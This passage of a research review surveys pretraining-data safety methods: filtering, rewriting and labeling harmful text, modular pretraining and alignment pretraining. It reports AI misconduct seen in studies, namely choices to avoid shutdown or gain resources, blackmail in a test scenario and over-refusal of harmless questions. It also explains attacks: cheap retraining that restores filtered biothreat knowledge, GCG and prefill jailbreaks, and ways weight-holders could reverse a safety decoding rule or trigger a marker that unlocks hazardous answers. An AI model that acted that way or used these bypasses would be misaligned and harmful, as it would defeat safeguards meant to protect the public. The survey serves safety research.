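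Subtracting the score expected from guessing is the right method, but the resulting 33% makes the change look larger than it was. The unfiltered model, which Anthropic describes only as medium-sized, scored only slightly above chance, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin. By the same calculation, the *Deep Ignorance* filter with the classifier in the cooldown removed half of the margin over guessing when the answer options were shown, and nearly all of it when they weren't. The models and question sets differ, so the comparison is rough.

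Anthropic's team tested its filtering classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it only to check what the small model flagged. A model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team attributed this to differences between real web pages and the synthetic test documents. It then used the small classifier alone.

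Chen and colleagues left tampering to future work, so their result says nothing about how long the reduction would last.

### Eighty dollars of computing

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model trains by filling in hidden letters in millions of these strings, and researchers use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested data filtering on the ESM-2 family. ESM-2 is a sensible choice because developers who adapt an existing biological model start from it far more often than from any other, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*.

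The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124 on average. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Most of the decline was in one viral family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best. In some other families, the filter made almost no difference.

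Training the filtered models on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79.

### Do the results conflict?

The two papers' results conflict much less than they seem to, because the computing costs are about the same. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of the 10,000-step runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the amount of training their models withstood, while Maiwald and colleagues present it as roughly the amount needed to recover what the filter removed.

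| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Further training | 305 million tokens | Up to about 1.4 billion tokens |
| As a share of pretraining | Under 0.06% | About 0.4% |
| Computing bill | About $50 per run | $47 to $79 |
| Missing data | Research papers that experts had selected | Sequences from public databases, classified by virus |

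The protein models needed more retraining relative to the length of pretraining. The two teams judge their results differently because they use different comparisons. A figure of 10,000 steps is a large improvement over post-training safeguards that fail within a few hundred, but it is very little compared with what an individual can afford. O'Brien and colleagues themselves call it "not a very large amount".

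The main difference is how easy the missing data is to get. Anyone can download viral protein sequences, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably leave the cost of finding them out of their estimate. For weapons-related text, O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bottleneck. They note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and infer that a good retraining set might cost tens of thousands of dollars. I would be cautious about that inference, because the $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for subjects other than biology. The papers were already public, so the money spent on them went toward selecting them, a task language models are getting better at. On the other hand, truly dangerous instructions may be much harder to find than research papers.

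The protection a filter gives an open model therefore depends mainly on how hard the missing data are to replace. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly says that filtering a biological model's training data slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it when the data are public and the weights are open. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most sensitive data as well. Their results offer some support for this, because models trained without a virus family generally didn't pick up the missing ability from other families.

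### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole article about water-saving greenhouses because one sentence mentions *E. coli* is wasteful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" can mean a pathogen or malicious software. They then either left the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

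Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to have dangerous abilities. They therefore used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. When they replaced medical text with placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They became slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects.

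Placeholders also made the knowledge harder to restore. Retraining the model to recover it took 13 times as many tokens as it did after a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After whole-document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, well short of the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies covered different subjects and used different model sizes and unlearning methods, and I wouldn't treat either number as a constant.

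A model that knows no medicine can still learn to decline medical questions. After refusal training, the placeholder model declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did poorly, declining ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the placeholder model was telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it can refuse questions about a whole missing subject but not about just part of one. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation.

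### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach keeps the dangerous text in the training data but controls where the model stores the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested an early version on a 0.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers directed what the model learned from 20 virology-related words into a small set of neurons that they could later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve some of the model's neurons and attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved parts. When the model trains on text labeled as safe, they switch off the reserved parts, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabeled text can change any part of the model. After training, they set the reserved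 weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for the unlearning method and 85 to 92 million for ordinary filtering. The technique was about as resistant to restoration as filtering, and it needed 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. Its advantage is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. Once the model has learned to store labeled biology in the reserved neurons, it tends to store unlabeled biology there too. With filtering, any biology the filter misses trains the whole model.

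In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When every document was labeled, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half the labels were missing, the filtered models did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for the model with modules switched off.

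Modules also let a company keep the knowledge for vetted users, which filtering can't do in a single training run. The company could switch the virology module on only for them, and delete it before releasing the weights openly. But the evidence is still limited, because the tamper test allowed only about half a million tokens of retraining, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would strengthen or erode the separation.

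*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also goes beyond filtering. While a model trains on a filtered corpus, the method regularly interrupts to adjust the weights so that text on the unwanted subject becomes less likely. At 1 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. This is the largest gain over filtering so far, but the gain is in how slowly a model relearns, so the objection about parameterization may apply here too.

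### Larger models

Filtering had more effect on larger models in every study that compared sizes. Rathi and Radford found this up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can do from any text, while large models also learn the details of each subject, which they can get only from text about it.

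The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen without the filtered ones getting safer. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones still improved at predicting viral mutations, but only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones, so the gap grew. A large filtered model may therefore be more capable in the forbidden subject than a small unfiltered one.

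Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could also reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few that a user supplies. The evidence on retraining is also mixed. Larger protein models needed more tokens to recover, but Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training. All of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and none of the experiments included images or sound.

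### What legitimate science loses

The *Deep Ignorance* word list covers a lot of ordinary medicine. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and elvitegravir, an HIV drug, and under the strong filter any two terms are enough to delete a document. In the team's tests, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. More than a third of the test documents were threat-related, a far higher share than on the web, so the list's precision on real web pages must be lower. When the team added a classifier that flagged only documents it scored as more likely than not to be threat-related, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the word list alone removed.

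Standard tests would mostly miss this loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology knowledge with high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP, the threat-related test, but that overlap also makes them the subjects where filtering is most likely to hurt performance. WMDP's own questions had to be safe to publish, so many of them cover ordinary science. One asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and nondividing cells, something a gene therapist would want to know. If filtering makes a model get that question wrong, the lower score is counted as an improvement in safety.

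Developers can reduce the damage by adjusting the filter. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, and that a more moderate threshold caused no significant drop. However, Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

For models that a company hosts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of dual-use research, since a model trained on filtered data can still use documents it is given. Someone who downloads a filtered open model for vaccine research has to supply the papers or retrain the model on them, as an attacker would.

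## Should harmful text be deleted, rewritten or labeled?

Deleting text works best against facts that appear in few documents, such as the details of a laboratory protocol. It works less well against behavior, such as insulting people or helping eagerly with a crime, because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. In several small experiments, models behaved more safely when developers kept harmful text in the corpus but either labeled it or rewrote it to explain the harm.

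In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried all three treatments on English web text. They trained one version of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ordinary data and the next with the harmful text removed. They then added rewritten text, refusals, moral lessons and finally a warning label to the training data for later versions.

### Scoring the text

Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the harmful text. It read about 10,000 examples, scored each from 0 to 5 and gave a short reason. They used the scores to decide what to do with the text.

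| Score | Examples from the scoring instructions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Keep |
| 1 | Mild profanity, a mention of alcohol | Rewrite |
| 2 | Minor insults, amateur medical advice, a brief mention of politics | Rewrite |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, a brief mention of self-harm | Rewrite |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to crime | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
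| 5 | Violent threats, instructions for illegal acts, private people's details | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

Two models that need less compute then scored the full corpus: a 7-billion-parameter language model with the same instructions, and a small classifier trained on the scored examples. The team used the higher of the two scores, which raises recall but lowers precision. Language models can badly misjudge harmless pages. In the team's trials, one gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing a "suggestion of self-harm", probably because the article opened with a joke about the earth burning up.

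The scale is strict even when a model applies it correctly. A page that mentions someone's religion or offers homemade tax advice can score a 2. The "safe" subset includes only pages that scored 0, so it excludes a lot of ordinary writing along with abuse.

Another option is to sort pages by intent. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) separates "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it. A forum that glamorizes suicide is toxic, and a clinic's recovery program is topical. In the web corpora the paper analyzes, 2.1% to 4.1% of the content was toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% was topical. A team that deletes pages by subject loses both kinds. Topical pages already discuss harm without promoting it, which is what rewriting tries to achieve, so they are probably the easiest safety data to obtain.

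### Rewriting it

For text that scored 1 to 3, Maini and colleagues used recontextualization, which means rewriting harmful text to present its information within an explanation of the harm. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite each text in one of a dozen formats chosen at random, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and a child. They told the model to write for middle school students, keep all the main ideas, explain why anything sensitive was sensitive, and make every sentence safe to quote alone. Early versions of the instructions produced bland summaries that skipped important details, and asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

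Rewriting harmful text can remove facts and add invented details, and 100 billion tokens are too many to check by hand. In one example, the original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and the rewrite is a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The published part of the rewrite leaves out the place and the year, and the child describes people hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention.

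The team instead turned each text that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which somebody makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests an alternative. To make the dialogues more varied, the team replaced the speakers' labels with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. It then had the Llama model turn the dialogues into the moral education texts, which are articles on the ethical point in the style of an educational website.

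Some of the benefit of the refusal dialogues may come simply from the model seeing far more refusals than it usually would.

### Labeling it

Labeling text for safety during pretraining goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023). Earlier researchers had used codes at the start of a text to control properties such as its style. Korbak and colleagues put a code meaning "good" or "bad" before every sentence, depending on a classifier's score. An ordinary model learns *p*(sentence | earlier text), while a model trained this way learns *p*(sentence | earlier text, code). When the model writes for users, the developer prompts it with the "good" code.

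Suppose 1% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of them without flagging anything else. An ordinary model that imitated the corpus perfectly would write a toxic sentence 1% of the time. A model trained with the codes and prompted with "good" would do so about 0.1% of the time, because a tenth of the toxic sentences are mislabeled "good". The model can still learn vocabulary and facts from the sentences marked "bad".

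Korbak and colleagues tested this on models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The average toxicity of the models' writing, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting the worst documents also worked well. But when the aim was to avoid leaking private information or to write tidy code, deletion reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

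Introducing the labels later in training was less effective. On private information, models that used labels throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. Models that trained normally for the first half and used labels for the second scored 0.0018, and those that used labels only for the last tenth scored 0.0023. However, the same program assigned the labels and graded the results, so any toxic or private text it fails to recognize would be missing from the scores too. The labeled models were also far from secure, and automated attackers were still finding prompts that elicited worse text after ten rounds.

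Maini and colleagues used a single warning token instead of two codes. They inserted it at random positions, only in text that had scored as unsafe. The inserted tokens amounted to 5% of the text's length, which worked better than 3% or 10%. A model trained this way learns to assign the warning token a higher probability in harmful passages, so that probability can be used to detect them.

The team's decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this warning token to filter what the model writes. It builds on beam search, a common way of turning a model's probabilities into text, which keeps several partial answers and extends each with likely next tokens. Safe Beam Search also checks how likely the warning token is to come next after each candidate. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest warning probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the rest. If four candidates have warning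 probabilities of 20%, 15%, 2% and 1%, it discards the first two, however fluent they are.

Like an output screen, this decoding method protects a model only if the company hosts it. Someone with the weights could even reverse the rule and keep the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.

### What each treatment added

To compare the treatments, Maini and colleagues gave every model the same instruction training, including examples of refusals. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics and measured how many harmful requests each model complied with. This test is demanding because benign fine-tuning often weakens refusals.

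| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text and other standard data | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| Plus the warning token and its decoding method | About 8% |

Maini and colleagues report that their full method lowered the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. Deletion alone made the model less safe, raising the rate by 5 percentage points. Adding rewritten text to the safe subset then lowered it by 10.2 points, and adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5. Moral education lowered it by 5.1 points, the smallest of the three gains, though they describe it as the largest. The order may have mattered, since moral education was added last, when there was less left to improve.

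The last row changes both the training data and the decoding, so the drop from 20% to 8% doesn't measure the effect of the label alone. The label's timing also matters. In a separate comparison, when the team used the warning token only in instruction training, the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%.

The differences were much smaller before that fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues write that all the instruction-tuned models had attack success rates near zero, but also that the mathematics training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would put it at roughly 10% beforehand. Either way, a developer who tested the models only after instruction tuning would have seen little reason to prefer one corpus over another.

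General ability hardly changed. Models trained on the mixtures without the warning token all averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine standard tests. However, the models were too weak for some of the tests to reveal much. They scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, so the test could easily miss a loss of specialist knowledge.

The paper gives two accounts of over-refusal (declining harmless requests). The introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, while the results section, based on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, finds none. Later work by an overlapping team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, suggests that the effect depends on decoding. Models trained on the safety data from early on refused slightly fewer harmless requests with ordinary decoding. They refused slightly more with the warning-token decoding, though the answers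 they did give were more often helpful.

### When to start

The same study tested when in pretraining to introduce the rewritten text, refusals and warning tokens. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and introduced this material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text scored as safe. The best starting point depended on how the model would later generate text.

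| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, warning-token decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Attack strings optimized against the model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

In the last row, a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. This method, called GCG, requires access to the model's weights.

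The researchers suggest that a model benefits from learning the basics of language before it trains on safety material, which it may then connect to concepts it already has. Introducing the warning token early gives the model more practice at predicting it, and the decoding method relies on accurate predictions. The models' internal states fit this explanation, since a simple classifier separated harmful from safe text most cleanly in models trained with warning tokens from the start.

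Timing and quantity are hard to separate here. A model that starts seeing safety material 60% of the way through training has only 240 billion tokens left, so it also sees much less of that material. The researchers reply that more material did not consistently make models safer. This is a good answer for ordinary decoding, where starting partway through worked better than starting at the beginning, but a weaker one for warning-token decoding, where the earliest start usually worked best, as one would expect if only quantity mattered.

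Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding, which supports the earlier finding about deletion. It also answered fewer factual questions correctly, scoring 6.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the safety material from the start. In *Safety Pretraining*, however, deletion barely lowered TriviaQA scores (34.6%, compared with 35.2% for raw data), so the size of this loss probably depends on the setup.

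The results for ordinary decoding are the relevant ones for a team that releases its weights, because users will choose how to run the model. Those results support introducing the safety material about a fifth of the way through training. A company that hosts its model and always uses the warning-token decoding would usually do better to introduce the material from the start.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

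In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further by adding toxic text without rewriting or labeling it. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and varied the proportion of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%.

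Their reasoning starts from how models represent concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal states, but a model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's "entanglement" by its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here each *v* is a direction of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and slang are 60 degrees apart, their overlap is 0.5, and pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it half a unit away from slang. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the team added more examples of it. More toxic text might therefore give a language model a less entangled direction for toxicity, which developers could suppress with less damage to other concepts.

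The team tried several ways of suppressing toxic output, including a prompt asking for respectful language and steering, which shifts the model's internal states away from toxicity as it writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' writing on two sets of test prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
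|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but with every correction it was less toxic. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose at higher proportions. Li and colleagues caution that the best proportion will differ for other models.

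The striking figures for strong steering call for some caution, because it also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the model trained on 4chan suffered more. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The results for weak steering and DPO are more convincing, because scores improved on both tests and prediction of ordinary text hardly suffered.

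Li and colleagues also ran GCG attacks on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests, which is small enough to be chance. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

Filtering had already removed most of the toxic text from C4 before the experiment began. The results are therefore a better argument against cleaning a corpus too thoroughly than for adding 4chan posts to an ordinary web crawl, which already contains some abuse.

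### The deletion paradox

In the previous section, deleting documents about biological threats reduced models' knowledge of them. Here, deleting harmful text made models comply with more harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because deletion affects knowledge differently from propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Unlike a precise scientific fact, a propensity such as rudeness doesn't depend on a small set of documents.

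Deleting harmful text works better against harms that require specialist knowledge than against those that don't. A model that lacks the relevant biology might agree to help make a pathogen more infectious, but its answer would be useless. To write a message that will humiliate a classmate, a model needs only ordinary English and some idea of what hurts people, which it could learn from novels. Deleting bullying from the corpus doesn't remove that ability, but it may remove the examples that would have taught the model to recognize bullying.

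The two kinds of experiment also measure different things, since a biology test checks knowledge and attack success rates mostly reflect willingness.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their idea on two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on standard data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They attacked both in several ways and graded the replies to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and it was considerably more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. Circuit breaking, a post-training defense, protected both models well.

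This supports the distinction, but results from two models of 1.7 billion parameters aren't enough to settle it, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that large models would behave the same way. The test also provides little evidence about rewriting, since the model they chose represents deletion.

There is less direct evidence that deletion makes a model worse at recognizing abuse. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect toxic text from their models' internal states. Adding 4chan posts to the training data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, although more parts of the model were especially good at detecting toxicity. In *Safety Pretraining*, deleting so much harmless text along with the abuse could explain some of the damage. Nobody has yet trained a large model to separate these explanations. The models trained from scratch for these studies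 of behavior all had 1.7 billion parameters or fewer, learned mostly from English, and handled only text.

### Labeling dangerous facts

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that labeling dangerous facts is a good idea for models that a company keeps on its own servers. This goes against the view that deletion suits knowledge and labeling suits behavior. Their concern is that dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so a model that learns to refuse questions about biological weapons often refuses ordinary virology questions too. They think a model can distinguish the two better if it knows the dangerous answers.

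They started from finished chat models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on papers related to biological threats. They inserted a marker before each sentence that scored as hazardous, and these sentences made up about 40% of the corpus. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions in two forms, so that the models learned to give the dangerous answer when the marker came just before it and to refuse when there was no marker. In normal use, the company's software never inserts the marker.

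The main 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. Its average on general and biology questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained on the refusals but not the dangerous answers scored 1.9% on WMDP, but its general average fell to 47.9%.

When the questions had no answer options, the marked model refused 88% of the threat-related ones. It also refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, which is lower than the 48% for the model trained only on refusals but would still frustrate a virologist.

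Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge itself made the refusals more precise by varying the share of dangerous answers in the fine-tuning data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. The medical filtering experiments in the previous section are consistent with this, since the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another.

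The method's security depends on the marker. Typing the marker into a question didn't unlock the answers, and the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But someone with the weights could insert the marker directly before the answer, where the model learned to respond to it. Lee and colleagues exclude that case from their claims. In an openly released model, the marker could therefore unlock dangerous knowledge that the developers had deliberately taught. A model that never trained on the papers wouldn't have that knowledge.

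## Does safe data produce safe behavior?

Safe data helps, but a model trained on a corpus with no harmful documents can still give harmful answers. Models combine facts, and they learn habits as well as information from their training text. Some of those habits come from documents that neither a filter nor a human reader would flag.

### A recipe assembled from warnings

*Beyond Safe Data* uses a world of invented drugs to test whether removing harmful text is enough. A sentence that starts from a drug and names its bad effect counts as a warning, while one that starts from the bad effect and names a drug that causes it counts as a recipe. Li and colleagues deleted the recipes from one model's pretraining data but kept the warnings, along with sentences that start from a good effect, such as lower blood pressure, and name a drug that produces it.

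In post-training, the model learned to refuse requests for recipes. But when the researchers supplied the start of its answer, it named a correct drug up to 30.6% of the time, although it had never trained on a recipe. The warnings it trained on contained the facts, and the sentences about good effects had presumably taught it to go from an effect to a drug that causes it.

| What happened to the recipes | Harmful answers, opening supplied | Harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning |
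|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to call the effect dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Deleted, along with the warnings | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Deleted, with safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The data were arguably never safe, since the warnings contained every dangerous fact. The third row supports this view, because without the warnings the model had nothing to reverse. It also lost much of its ability to answer legitimate questions. The result is therefore mainly about dual-use knowledge. A filter that judges one sentence at a time can't catch a danger that arises from combining two harmless sentences. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens in real subjects, but reversing a fact is about the simplest combination possible, and a model with only 135 million parameters could do it.

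### Safety reflections

The last row of the table shows the researchers' remedy, Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split every document at sentence ends into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and they insert the label right after the segment. After an "unsafe" label, they add the end-of-text token so the model learns to stop there. They treat the answers in post-training the same way.

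A model trained this way repeatedly pauses to assess what it has just written. In one test, the researchers supplied the start of an answer about breaking into a car. The model finished the sentence, labeled the text as concerning illegal acts, and stopped. It can still write most of a harmful segment before assessing it.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on real text, training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English educational web pages. They compared models with reflections in pretraining only, post-training only, both or neither. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, and when GCG searched for attack strings on two sets of requests.

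| Where the reflections were | Opening supplied | GCG, first set | GCG, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% | 21% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 22% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 5% | 7% |
| Both stages | 7% | 3% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Reflections in pretraining alone did nothing against these attacks, probably because ordinary post-training data contain no reflections, so the model stops producing them. When post-training included reflections, adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining failures by 41% to 79%. The model also recognized more unsafe answers (91%, up from 80%), with slightly lower precision. The advantage in recognizing unsafe text shrank as models grew, up to the largest size tested (4 billion parameters), so it may matter less at commercial scale.

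The method remains effective after fine-tuning only if a company controls the fine-tuning. The company mixes about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data, and its software prompts the model to begin each answer with a reflection. With both measures, the attack success rate was 0% after training on school mathematics and 7% after training on harmful examples. Without them, the rates were 21% and 80%. Like the warning-token decoding in the previous section, these measures protect hosted models much better than downloaded ones.

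### Text about AI

Web crawls contain a lot of writing about AI systems that lie to their makers or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. A model that is told it is an AI assistant might predict that it will act the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on English web text, varying only the material about AI. For one model, they used a word-list filter to remove documents about AI and about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept all the web text and mixed in about 1% synthetic news articles, papers and stories about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in the texts given to one model, and considers the bad option but rejects it in those given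 to the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for instance by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The team had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of the questions, so the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, are the fairer test. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

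| Text about AI in the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Filtering them out helped, but adding millions of misaligned examples made no difference on the textbook questions. The team suspects that its filtered model knew little about the dilemmas in those questions. A reader discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong guessed that removing text about AI would indirectly make models less aligned.

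The models then went through identical post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with aligned examples. The model trained with misaligned examples also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which was similar to the result with 4chan posts.

Developers may not need to add aligned examples from the start. Without the special prompt, post-trained models chose badly 13.2% of the time when the examples appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when the team added at most a tenth as much of this data in a short final stage. The examples lowered scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

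They did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied the same problem in an artificial setting. The share of misaligned data in pretraining had little effect on how far misbehavior spread from easy tasks, but a greater effect for hard ones.

### From test questions to conduct

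Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One version trained on 340 million tokens of aligned examples, one on the same amount of misaligned examples, and one on neither. All three then trained on mathematics and code to learn to reason, with no safety training.

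On the original questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps between them. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the version trained on aligned examples did no better than the one trained on misaligned examples, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent for the model.

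Anthropic got better results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) by training models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5.

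OpenAI trained on scenarios about AIs in general, while many of Anthropic's documents described the specific character its model would later play and the reasons for that character's choices. Their reinforcement learning also differed, with Anthropic rewarding harmlessness and OpenAI rewarding correct answers. Either difference could explain the results.

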